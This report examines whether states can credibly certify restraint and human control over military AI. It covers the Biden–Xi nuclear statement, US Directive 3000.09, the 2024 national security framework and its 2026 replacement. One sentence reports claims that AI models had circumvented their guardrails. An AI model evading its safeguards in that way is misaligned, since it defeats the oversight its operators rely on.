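
Claims of restraint are more useful when they concern hardware or visible conduct. A promise that a certain type of drone carries no processor for recognising targets can be partly checked, because an enemy that recovers one can take it apart. The Israeli Harpy, a drone from the early 1990s that finds and destroys radar transmitters, suggests a limit to this approach. Just Security considers it arguably autonomous by the Pentagon's definition, but it predates modern AI by decades, so a ban on advanced processors would miss it.

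### The Biden–Xi statement on nuclear weapons

The best-known restraint claim about military AI is a single sentence from the meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Sullivan told reporters that the two countries had never made such a statement before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024).

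The pledge was much narrower than some people had expected. A year earlier, the *South China Morning Post* had reported that the presidents were about to pledge a ban on AI in autonomous weapons, such as drones, and in the control of nuclear warheads. Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023) found no sign that either country would accept a binding restriction. Both countries had much to give up on drones but little on nuclear weapons, and the pledge covered only nuclear weapons.

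The wording is weak in three ways. The presidents affirmed a need for human control but did not promise to act on it. They left "human control" undefined, so an officer with two minutes to approve a machine's recommendation might count. They also mentioned only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so AI could still detect the apparent attack, estimate its size and rank the possible responses before a president decided anything.

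Other governments have used wider wording. Two months before the Lima meeting, a summit in Seoul adopted a non-binding text that called for human control and involvement in "all actions" concerning the use of nuclear weapons. Fortune (2024) reported that China did not sign it. France and Britain have a policy of keeping humans in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use, which appears to include the warning and the transmission of the order. Paraphrases can also make the Lima sentence sound broader than it is. Tsinghua CISS, a research centre in Beijing, describes a consensus that nuclear weapons are "always under human control", which covers the weapons as well as the decision to use them.

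As a claim about behaviour, the sentence was easy to believe and gave little new information. Leaders rarely want to give up their most important decision, and Sullivan said at the time that neither country had been about to hand its nuclear weapons to AI (The Star, *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons*, 2024). If a rival was already almost certain that the other side kept humans in charge, an unverified statement could add little to its confidence.

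The sentence did suggest some willingness on China's part to deal with the United States. Sullivan recalls that it took more than a year to negotiate. Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so agreeing to talks on the subject could expose a difference between China and Russia. This was a small diplomatic concession, but a government with no interest in managing the risk would probably not have made it.

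Outsiders have few ways to confirm the claim. They can read doctrine and law. The American defence act for fiscal year 2025, as recorded in AGORA, an archive of AI legislation, makes it US policy that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. Intelligence agencies may learn from intercepts or defectors how crews train, but they would struggle to show that no automatic system exists. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, built to pass on launch orders if an attack killed the leadership, entered service in the 1980s, and the Western public learned of it only in the 1990s. By most accounts a crew in a bunker still had to make the final decision, so Perimeter might have been consistent with the wording Biden and Xi later chose.

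Neither government has strengthened the Lima sentence much, though neither appears to have withdrawn it. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly, in *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), noted the Chinese and American statement, demanded human control over nuclear command systems as a whole, and urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies to that effect. The vote was 118 to 9 with 44 abstentions; the United States voted against and China abstained. In RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, Mennesson and Harjani explain that the United States, Britain and France objected that the text ignored AI's possible benefits for nuclear command, and that China's reasoning was similar. These votes do not contradict the Lima sentence, but they suggest that both countries want to keep AI in the parts of the system that the sentence leaves out.

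In November 2026 President Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced a broader understanding afterwards. Reuters (2026), in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, quotes three versions of it from him. He first said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that no major operation should start without a human being involved. Letting a drone pick its own target in a small skirmish would breach the first version but probably not the other two. Ordering an offensive and leaving every later choice to machines would satisfy the third. Searches found no agreed text or Chinese confirmation, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reports that neither side has explained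 how the agreement will work.

The scope has grown since Lima in 2024, because a nuclear launch would surely be a major military action. But "involved" is a weaker word than "control", so the Shenzhen announcement gives a rival less exact language to rely on.

### Sharing safety practice with an enemy

The United States and the Soviet Union were able to discuss nuclear safety while still building weapons against each other. In the early 1960s the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from arming a weapon without a code from higher authority. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the idea in a public speech. The Kennedy administration hoped that Moscow would fit similar locks, because an unauthorised Soviet launch would have endangered Americans. Accounts differ on how much technical detail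 American officials later offered in private.

This kind of sharing needs little trust. The United States gained if the Soviet Union copied the idea and lost little if it did not, as long as the speech gave away no codes or circuits. The Soviet Union developed its own locks, though the Americans could not tell from outside how many weapons had them. The locks also illustrate the usability problem, since a government is more willing to keep a weapon near the front line if a rogue officer cannot fire it.

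AI safety methods may be harder to share than locks. A technique that makes a model follow orders more reliably also makes it a better weapon, so a state would need to separate the safety benefit from the military one before describing the technique to a rival.

In September 1971 the two governments went further and signed an agreement on reducing the risk of accidental nuclear war. Each agreed to maintain and improve its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use, but only "as it deems necessary". This was a safety-practice claim, but each side set its own standard and the agreement created no inspections to check it.

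The rest of the agreement required each side to notify the other of certain events. Each had to report immediately any accident that might lead to a nuclear detonation and create a risk of war. It had to do the same if its warning systems detected unidentified objects or signs of interference that could create such a risk. It also had to give advance notice of missile launches that would go beyond its own territory toward the other side. The launch rule was the easiest to check, because a missile that appeared on radar without notice was evidence of a breach.

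The United States and China have the beginnings of a similar arrangement. In September 2026 they announced a channel for AI incidents and faster work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. The 1971 agreement specified both. A military AI version might require each side to notify the other when an armed drone loses contact with its operator near a border, or when faulty software produces a false warning of attack.

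### Sample clauses

Drafters can borrow a clause on publishing nuclear doctrine from the General Assembly's resolution. A U.S. Senate bill (2026) would require that operators can detect unintended behaviour in AI systems and "disengage or deactivate" systems that show it. The table below adapts both texts and adds other clauses. "Good" means that a rival could usually detect a breach with public documents or its own intelligence. "Partial" means that it would need records, a demonstration or a captured weapon, and could still miss a breach elsewhere. "Poor" means that a breach would normally look the same as compliance. The grades assume no international inspection, and better methods of proof could raise some of them.

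| Sample clause | Type | What could check it | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We will give notice before testing an armed autonomous aircraft beyond our own airspace." | Safety practice | Radar and satellites, if they can tell the aircraft from one with a remote pilot | Good for the flight, partial for the autonomy |
| "We have published a doctrine that keeps nuclear command systems under human control." | Safety practice | Anyone can read the doctrine, but few can see whether crews follow it | Good for publication, poor for practice |
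| "We will report within 24 hours any armed drone that loses contact with its operator and crosses a border." | Safety practice | The neighbour may see the drone, but not why it came | Partial |
| "An office outside the program has reviewed every loitering munition in service." | Safety practice | Review records, which may omit a secret program | Partial |
| "Operators can deactivate any deployed system that behaves in unintended ways." | Safety practice | A demonstration, valid for that unit and that version of its software | Partial |
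| "Our Type X drones carry no processor able to recognise targets." | Restraint | Dismantling a captured or surrendered drone | Partial |
| "An operator approves each target before our drones attack." | Restraint | Logs that the state itself keeps; perhaps attacks under total jamming | Poor |
| "Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons." | Restraint | Law, doctrine and rare intelligence from insiders | Poor |
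| "No major military operation begins without a human being involved." | Restraint | Almost nothing, because nearly every operation involves somebody | Poor |
| "We possess no software able to select targets without a human." | Restraint | A leak could disprove it, but no search could confirm it | Poor |

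## Domestic oversight to certify: the American rules of 2012 to 2024

Before a state can certify its oversight of military AI, it needs rules and officials of its own. The fullest published example is American. In 2012 the United States became the first country to publish a detailed policy on autonomous weapons, according to Human Rights Watch (2023). The Defense Department revised it in January 2023, and in October 2024 the White House added a framework for most other uses of AI in national security. The Trump administration has since rescinded the memorandum behind that framework, but all of these rules stood at the end of 2024. An honest American certificate dated 31 December 2024 might have read:

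The Defense Department's rules for autonomous weapons require realistic tests, a legal review and a design that leaves room for human judgment over the use of force. Senior officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, but the deputy secretary can waive this requirement for urgent military need. The rules do not cover cyber weapons or the Central Intelligence Agency. A separate framework bans some other uses of AI in national security and will require safeguards for others from April 2025. By the end of 2025, Congress will receive its first list of weapons that were approved, refused or granted a waiver.

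This claim is about safety practice, and mostly about rules. The United States could not have certified that a person approves every attack, because no rule required that approval. It also could not have certified that every autonomous weapon in service had passed senior review, because one the navy had used for more than forty years was exempt.

### Which weapons the directive covers

Directive 3000.09 sets the policy on weapons. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) was the first version, and its *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) replaced it. Both distinguish autonomous weapons from semi-autonomous ones, which are "intended to only engage" targets that an operator has selected. Some autonomous weapons are operator-supervised, meaning a person can step in and stop an attack but does not have to approve it.

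The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may select a specific group, such as one formation of tanks, but not a whole class of targets. A missile sent to destroy any tank of a certain model is therefore autonomous.

The definition depends on what the military intends, so the Pentagon can class a drone as semi-autonomous even if its software could choose targets. The directive forbids commanders to use or modify such a drone as an autonomous weapon without the necessary approval. To prevent such use, the 2012 version also required that a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle be designed not to pick new targets if it lost contact with its operator. The 2023 version drops that requirement and requires only that the weapon have no mode in which it is intended to act autonomously.

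The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles, mines, unguided munitions or systems that are not weapons. The last exclusion probably covers software that recommends targets to an officer who then orders a strike with a separate weapon. Human Rights Watch adds that the directive binds only the Defense Department and so does not cover the CIA, which has played an active part in armed drone operations.

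### Human judgment without a human in the loop

Under the directive's central rule, a weapon's design must leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that it never uses the phrase "human in the loop", meaning a person who approves each attack, and that the drafters left the phrase out on purpose. Many people, including some senior officers, have still taken the rule to require such a person. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), however, the rule requires a person to assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate autonomously.

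Horowitz's examples show how far the human judgment can be from the attack. An operator normally has direct control of the Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that has protected American ships since 1980, but can switch it to an automatic mode when too many missiles arrive at once. Horowitz counts that switch as human judgment. A future missile might use computer vision to look for a target after launch, when nobody could call it back. This too would satisfy the rule, because a commander authorised the use of force and an operator launched the missile.

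Human Rights Watch objects that neither version of the directive makes clear what level of judgment is appropriate or who decides. The government had answered a similar complaint in a 2018 white paper, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), by saying that "appropriate" is a flexible term and that the right level differs between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of one weapon. That flexibility is reasonable in an engineering rule but makes the rule a poor basis for a certificate, because a rival could hardly ever show that the level of judgment behind an attack had been inappropriate.

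The revision also removed several references to "control". A Pentagon official told civil-society groups that the word had raised questions about how control differed from judgment. If the United States had certified "human control" over weapons, the language Biden and Xi used for nuclear decisions, it would therefore have gone further than the department's own rules.

The directive bans no weapon, although people both outside and inside the Defense Department have misread it. Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, recalls that Human Rights Watch called the 2012 version a moratorium on fully autonomous weapons, while some leaders inside the department treated it as a bureaucratic barrier to building them. Campaigners no longer read it as a moratorium. Mary Wareham, who helped found the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, called the revised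 directive "not a policy of self-restraint" in Breaking Defense's *DoD's clarified AI policy flashes 'green light' for robotic weapons* (2023).

### What the tests must show

The directive's testing requirement is its widest, covering semi-autonomous weapons as well as autonomous ones, however the department buys them. Testers must find out whether a weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must finish an attack within the time and area that its commander intended, or else stop or ask for instructions; the 2012 version mentioned only the time. Testers must also look for unexpected behaviour and confirm that developers can quickly reprogram any AI with new data. Software changes made after the first operational tests need further testing to show that critical safety features still work.

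The directive gives one of the undersecretaries the job of overseeing minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but sets no thresholds itself. Human Rights Watch notes that the tests must now provide "sufficient confidence" in a weapon, where the 2012 version said "ensure". The glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". One state might accept a mistaken attack in every thousand and another in every twenty, and both could truthfully certify that they had tested to an acceptable level.

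Another criticism from Human Rights Watch seems weaker. The group fears that a new definition of "unintended engagement" covers attacks on the wrong target but not unintended harm from attacks on the right one. The Pentagon official replied that the change was meant to broaden the term, and the definition does still include unacceptable collateral damage.

### Senior review

Autonomous weapons outside certain exempt categories need two further approvals, each from three officials. Here is what those officials must verify, in shortened form.

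| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| **Who signs** | Undersecretary for policy; undersecretary for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Undersecretary for policy; undersecretary for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| **Human judgment** | The design allows for it | Demonstrations have shown that the weapon, training and doctrine allow for it |
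| **Failures** | The design minimises them | Safeguards are in place, and so is monitoring for changes that could cause failures |
| **Tests** | Plans exist | Tests have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions and shown that developers can correct it quickly |
| **Law** | A preliminary legal review is complete | A full legal review is complete |

Research, prototypes and early experiments come before formal development, so they need no review. But the directive counts any operational use, even of a prototype, as fielding, so a service cannot avoid the second review by calling a drone in combat an experiment. A weapon needs new approvals if changes to its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures take it beyond what the officials approved. A working group from the offices concerned, including the lawyers and testers, advises on these requirements.

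In CSIS's *The State of DOD AI and Autonomy Policy* (2024), Horowitz, who was still in office, called the process "a huge bureaucratic lift" and argued that nobody wants American weapons to work more than the Pentagon does. That self-interest makes safety claims fairly believable in peacetime, at least for faults that would hurt American forces or their missions.

#### Exemptions

The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review, along with non-lethal weapons that act against equipment, such as some jammers. It also exempts operator-supervised weapons, such as the Phalanx, that defend bases and crewed ships or vehicles against sudden or overwhelming attacks, as long as the weapons target equipment and not people.

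The Pentagon widened the defensive exemption in 2023, so the weapon no longer has to be at the base it protects. It may also defend uncrewed vehicles, and in that case the directive does not require the attack to be sudden or overwhelming. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that the word "defending" was "doing a ton of work". A supply robot crossing enemy territory could have an autonomous cannon and fire on a formation of tanks, which usually have people inside, without any senior approval.

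Horowitz defends the exemption by arguing that ordinary weapons reviews are enough for defensive systems, which have existed for decades. The argument is persuasive for guns on ships but less so for armed robots moving through enemy territory, because there is much less experience with them.

#### Waivers

The deputy secretary of defense can waive senior review "in cases of urgent military need" if one of the approving officials requests it. The testing rules and the rule on human judgment still apply. The 2012 version did not let a waiver cover the legal review. The 2023 version omits that exception, but another paragraph still requires the armed services to conduct legal reviews, so the change may matter little in practice.

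The directive does not define urgency, set an end date for waivers, or require the deputy secretary to tell anyone outside the department about them. Human Rights Watch urged the department to limit waivers and make the reviews transparent. A rival would worry most about the timing, since urgent need is most likely in a crisis or a war.

#### Has anyone used it?

In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review". Officials later became less open. One told civil-society groups in January 2023 that he could not comment on individual weapons, and DefenseScoop (2023) reported that the Pentagon had not verified whether any system had entered the process since the revision. DefenseScoop's *Congress to require rundown from DOD on approvals and deployments* (2024) described officials as still "tight-lipped" a year later.

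The United States might therefore have certified that every weapon requiring senior review had received it, and this might have been true only because no weapons required it. A statement with numbers, such as "officials reviewed five weapons and refused one", would be much better evidence of working oversight than "officials reviewed every weapon", even if both were true.

### The October 2024 framework

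Much military AI sorts intelligence, estimates damage or plans supplies rather than operating in a weapon, and Directive 3000.09 does not apply to it. *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024) ordered a framework for AI in national security systems, to cover the intelligence agencies and several civilian departments as well as the Pentagon. Part of the policy is in a classified annex that the public has not seen.

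The *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* leaves weapons to the directive and sorts other uses of AI by risk. It prohibits some uses, such as tracking people solely because they exercise their constitutional rights or inferring someone's religion from biometric data alone. Other prohibitions are conditional. For example, an agency may use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike, but only after rigorous testing and with trained people responsible for the estimate. The framework also forbids agencies to remove the human in the loop from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, so an American certificate could have used the phrase "human in the loop" for nuclear weapons, though not for conventional ones.

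The next category is high-impact uses, in which the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision that could seriously endanger national security, rights or safety. Examples include classifying a person as a suspected terrorist, tracking someone in real time for military action by biometrics alone, and deploying malicious software that lets AI spread by itself or damage critical infrastructure without human oversight. The last example covers some of the cyber weapons that the directive excludes, but without the two rounds of approval by undersecretaries.

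Before a high-impact use, an agency must compare the expected benefits with the risks, and should not go ahead unless the benefits meaningfully outweigh the risks that remain. It must also check the data, test the system in a realistic setting, train the operators and guard against overreliance on the system. People who did not develop the system should evaluate it "to the extent practicable". The agency must keep monitoring the system once it is in use.

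The framework gave agencies 180 days, until 22 April 2025, to start following these practices. They had 60 days, until 23 December 2024, to appoint a chief AI officer and set up an AI governance board of senior officials. A certificate signed on 31 December could have reported the appointments if agencies had met that deadline, but a statement that "our agencies follow these safeguards" would have been premature.

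#### Waivers by the agency's own officer

An agency's chief AI officer can waive one or more of the minimum practices for a particular system. The officer must find in writing that following the practice would increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety, unacceptably impede critical operations, or do exceptionally grave damage to national security. A waiver lasts up to a year and can be renewed.

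The objection is that the agency grants its own waivers. The chief AI officer, who decides on them, also advises on adopting AI, removes barriers to its use and normally chairs the governance board. The framework suggests the same officer as a possible independent evaluator. The memorandum justifies waivers by the need to balance safeguards against critical missions, and the framework limits them. The officer must consult officials such as those responsible for privacy and civil liberties, cannot delegate the decision, and must report each waiver to the head of the department and the president's national security adviser within three days.

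The Pentagon's waiver for weapons is stricter in one respect, because it requires approval from the department's second-highest official. The framework's waiver is easier for outsiders to follow. It expires, and the secretary of defense and the director of national intelligence each had to publish a yearly count of waivers granted and still active. A rival could have seen a sudden rise in this count, but not the reasons for it.

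#### What outsiders would have seen

Most of the other reporting stayed inside the executive branch. Each agency had to list its high-impact uses every year, including those under waiver, and send the list to the national security adviser, but the framework did not require anyone to publish it. Privacy and civil-liberties officers, or similar officials, had to report on their oversight to the head of the agency at least once a year, and to the public as far as secrecy allowed. Agencies also had to publish any categories they added to the prohibited and high-impact lists, with classified annexes where necessary. The framework created no rights enforceable in court, so an outsider who suspected a breach could not have sued under it.

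### Checks from outside the program

Some oversight comes from people who do not answer to the officers building a weapon. Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, and the director reports to Congress as well as to the secretary of defense. Under Directive 3000.09, the director oversees standards for realistic testing and evaluates whether weapons under the office's oversight have met them. The director also approves operational test plans, but only for major programs and others that the department has designated. A cheap drone might fall into neither group, in which case the service that wanted it would still have to test it but would not need the director to approve the plan.

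The Defense Department's inspector general can audit programs and investigate complaints, and reports to Congress. The secretary may stop an audit that would require access to sensitive operational plans or intelligence, but the inspector general must then inform Congress. The directive gives the inspector general no special role in reviewing autonomous weapons, so an audit would happen only if someone decided to start one.

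Congress has required more information in each of three annual defence acts, known as NDAAs:

- The U.S. Congress' *FY2024 NDAA, Section 251* (2023) makes the secretary brief the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive and explain why. The briefing comes after the change, so Congress gets no chance to object beforehand.
- The U.S. Congress' *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1066* requires yearly lists of lethal autonomous weapons that officials have approved, exempted by waiver, refused or are still reviewing. The first was due by 31 December 2025 and the requirement ends in 2029.
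- The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061*, which became law in December 2025, adds written notice of every waiver under the directive within 30 days, with the reason and expected duration.

President Biden signed the second of these acts on 23 December 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2025 NDAA*. On 31 December 2024, a certifier could have cited the yearly lists only as something still to come, and could not have cited prompt notice of waivers at all. The lists and notices must be unclassified but may have classified annexes. The acts require the secretary to send them to Congress but not to publish them, so a rival might see only what the committees chose to release.

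### The paper trail of one weapon

Suppose the army wants a drone that flies 100 kilometres into enemy territory, finds mobile missile launchers and attacks them without asking an operator. The drone needs senior review because it is autonomous and attacking launchers deep in enemy territory is not local defence. The table shows how the rules apply to it, including the later laws on notice to Congress.

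| Stage | Documents left behind | What Congress would routinely receive |
|---|---|---|
| Research and prototype | Contracts and records of experiments, but nothing that the directive requires | Budget requests, which may not describe the drone's autonomy |
| Request for review | Submission to the undersecretary for policy; any advice from the working group | The drone's name on the yearly list of weapons under review |
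| First approval | Preliminary legal review, test plans, design evidence and the three officials' decision | The same list, if the review is still open |
| Testing | Results, records of failures and, if the test director oversees the program, an independent evaluation | Possibly a passage in the test director's annual report |
| Second approval | Full legal review, training materials, monitoring plan and the three officials' decision | The drone's name and approval date |
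| Fielding | Certification that operators have had the required training | Nothing further |
| Software update | New test results and a judgment on whether the drone needs another review | Nothing, unless another review begins |
| Refusal, if it happens | The officials' decision, ideally with reasons | The drone's name on the list of weapons not approved |
| Waiver, if it happens | The request and the deputy secretary's decision | The yearly list and, since December 2025, notice within 30 days |

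A complete file of this kind would be good evidence that the process works, particularly if the early test results were bad and the officials made the army fix the drone. But the directive does not set a standard form for the approvals, so a file might contain three signatures and little reasoning.

The easiest way around the process would be to classify the drone differently at the start. The program office might argue that the launchers form a specific group that an operator has selected, which would make the drone semi-autonomous. Pentagon acquisition rules must then require someone to document why the drone is exempt, ideally before development and again before fielding. But the exemption would keep the drone off all of Congress's lists. If the department had 40 weapons with some autonomy and treated 36 as exempt, the lists could be accurate and name only four. Anyone checking the certificate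 would learn more from the 36 exemption records than from the four approvals.

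## Keeping a certificate true when the rules change: the United States in 2025 and 2026

An American certificate signed on 31 December 2024 would have contained a false statement by the summer of 2026. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed an order on AI in national security, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It rescinded President Biden's memorandum of October 2024 "and associated guidance". Biden's memorandum had lasted about 19 months, but the framework's safeguards for high-impact uses had applied for little more than 13 months because agencies had until April 2025 to adopt them.

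Rivals had some warning that the rules would change. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, recalls that Trump told officials in January 2025 to end Biden's measures regulating advanced AI models. The national security framework formally remained in force for another 16 months, so a certificate renewed at the end of 2025 would have been true but a poor guide to the rules in 2026.

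| Claim in the certificate of December 2024 | What the claim rests on | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The weapons rules require realistic tests, a legal review and room for human judgment | Pentagon directive | The president has ordered an update, but no new text is public |
| Senior officials approve certain autonomous weapons twice, unless the deputy secretary grants a waiver | Pentagon directive | As above, though a statute now requires notice of waivers to Congress |
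| A framework bans some other uses of AI and will require safeguards for others | Presidential memorandum | False since 5 June 2026 |
| Congress will receive yearly lists of weapons approved, refused or granted a waiver | Statute | Still required, until 2029 |

The ban on removing the human in the loop from nuclear decisions ended with the rest of the framework. Congress's statement of policy on nuclear weapons, which calls for "positive human actions", survived because it is in a defence act. NSPM-11 does not list the "associated guidance" it rescinds, so it is unclear whether this includes the instructions agencies wrote to carry out the framework.

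### What replaced the framework

NSPM-11 sets its policy under four headings, which it calls pillars:

- Adoption: agencies must speed up their use of AI and give staff the most advanced models without delay.
- Adaptation: they should draw on commercial and open-source AI from several suppliers, and build their own where that is unsuitable.
- Assurance: they must test AI systems and make sure that these are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". No company or adversary may be able to disable, degrade or materially modify a system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval.
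- Accountability: agencies may not use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or carry out unlawful surveillance. Commanders and agency heads are responsible for compliance.

Most of the detail was due within 90 days, by 3 September 2026. By then the Pentagon had to update Directive 3000.09, and an interagency committee and the White House budget office had to write a policy on AI in national security systems, including reporting requirements. A classified annex was due the same day. Standard testing methods and a strategy for managing AI risks were due a month later. Agencies must then review their rules every year.

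The old safeguards therefore ended as many as 90 days before their replacement was due. The gap matters most for software such as Maven, the Pentagon's AI platform for finding and managing targets. The framework could cover such software, but Directive 3000.09 probably does not. During the gap, a certificate could have cited the law of war, any remaining agency policies and the four pillars, but no presidential list of banned or high-impact uses.

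The requirements that took effect immediately are quite general. NSPM-11 defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". A drone might satisfy that definition if its operators discover a mistaken attack and correct the software before the next flight.

Waivers in Biden's framework set aside safeguards, but those in the new memorandum, NSPM-11, also serve a different purpose. NSPM-11 requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policy, and a waiver lets an agency head make an exception for up to a year. The agency head must report each exception to two presidential advisers within 30 days. If a certificate gave only the number of waivers, readers could mistake a count of suppliers kept on despite violations for a count of waived safeguards.

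NSPM-11 also affects other countries' certificates. It orders the director of national intelligence to give priority to foreign AI technology and uses, and to "AI governance and policies that pose a threat" to American security or competitiveness. The State Department must plan how to share the findings with allies. A state that reports its oversight rules to an international body should expect American analysts to compare the report with what they collect by other means. This could help expose false declarations, but it could also make honest states report less, since an account of which official can stop which program is useful to a foreign spy.

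### Two readings of the new memorandum

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, thinks NSPM-11 removed safeguards. Its *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) argues that the memorandum pays "lip service" to rights and gives agencies little idea how to protect them, whereas the 2024 framework set out concrete steps. EPIC also objects that the text refers to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", although constitutional protections extend to noncitizens.

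Klare, writing in *Arms Control Today*, sees the memorandum as part of a "more cautious, custodial stance". He cites its testing requirement, its ban on unlawful surveillance, and an executive order from three days earlier that lets developers submit advanced models for government review before release. He attributes the shift partly to AI models that had circumvented their guardrails and to the skill of one model, Claude Mythos, at finding software flaws.

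EPIC compares NSPM-11 with Biden's framework, while Klare compares it with Trump's own 2025 policy. Both comparisons seem fair, but anyone holding the 2024 certificate needs EPIC's, because that certificate described Biden's framework. Some of the restraints Klare cites add little to a certificate. A ban on unlawful surveillance forbids only what is already illegal, and the supplier rule restrains companies more than the army. The testing requirement could be more useful, depending on the methods agencies adopt.

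Horowitz, who led the 2023 revision of the weapons directive, finds "more continuity than change" in the memorandum, since both presidents made people in the chain of command accountable for AI. But he doubts that people will trust this White House to carry out the policy (Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*). A rival might share that doubt, and would then trust the same certificate more under one president than under another.

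### The update of Directive 3000.09

Searches in early December 2026, three months after the deadline, found no public text of an updated directive and no report that the Pentagon had issued one. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) covered the department's plans for autonomous weapons on 2 December without mentioning an update. So nobody outside the government can say what, if anything, has changed.

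The update may be late, or the Pentagon may have issued it in secret, but delay seems more likely. The department published both earlier versions, and in 2023 Horowitz explained the changes to reporters before the release, according to Breaking Defense. A 2023 law also requires the secretary to brief the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive, so an update would be hard to keep secret for long.

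The last text a foreign reader can rely on dates from January 2023, and since 3 September 2026 there has been reason to wonder whether it is still in force. The reader could ask the US government whether it is. Answering would reveal no military secret, so a refusal would be informative.

American politicians have also had trouble getting information. A week after Trump signed the memorandum, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how the update would prevent attacks on friendly troops and civilians. He worried that an adversary could trigger an accident with a hastily fielded weapon to make the United States lose its bases abroad. He also asked whether allies had received briefings on autonomous weapons in or crossing their territory. About a week later, *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, an article from the Washington news outlet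 NOTUS, reported that he had received no reply.

The offices that a certificate relies on can change even if the directive does not. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that Hegseth created a new manager for unmanned systems by memo in mid-2026. On 30 September he announced a new command for autonomous warfare, which is to have "service-like authorities" and is meant to begin operating by October 2027. An internal memo obtained by Vincent adds that if Congress does not pass the necessary legislation, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". The directive gives the armed services duties such as legal review. If the new command starts to develop its own drones, a certificate that names the services as responsible for these duties may be out of date.

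### "Always in the loop"

A certificate can also misdescribe a rule that has not changed. In June 2026 a Defense Department official told NOTUS that, under Directive 3000.09, a human operator "has always been in the loop" whenever the military uses autonomous systems.

The directive does not require a human in the loop, and its drafters deliberately left that phrase out of the 2023 version. The 2012 version, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, defined an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out before the revision that the directive did not require a human in the loop. The Pentagon's announcement, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), described a duty on commanders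 and operators to act with appropriate care and within the law of war.

The official may have meant only that a person always decides to switch on or launch the weapon. The statement would then be closer to the directive, but it would also be true of a mine, which nobody would describe as having a human in the loop. A rival who took the phrase in its usual sense would believe that an American must approve each attack.

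The official made this error by summarising the document with a familiar phrase that implies a stronger commitment than the text contains. As far as anyone can tell, the official did not intend to deceive. Anyone could check the statement because the 2023 text is public. If the Pentagon issues the next version in secret, foreign governments will have only such summaries to rely on.

Even when a person approves each target, the phrase "in the loop" does not show how carefully they reviewed it. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) cites reports that the United States selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its 2026 campaign against Iran, about ten times what was possible before Maven. If ten teams had shared that work evenly around the clock, each would have had about 14 minutes per target. A certificate could include the median time reviewers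 spent on a target, which would be better evidence of human judgment than the phrase alone.

### The dispute with Anthropic

In principle, a supplier could provide an outside check on an army by prohibiting certain uses of its software. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon barred the use of its Claude models in lethal autonomous weapons and in domestic mass surveillance.

On 9 January 2026, Hegseth told the Pentagon to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). Anthropic refused to drop its limits. Hegseth replied that only the Pentagon could set the rules for its use of AI, and declared the company a "supply chain risk", which Klare says essentially barred it from federal contracts. The Pentagon signed a contract with OpenAI instead. The dispute was in federal court as of September.

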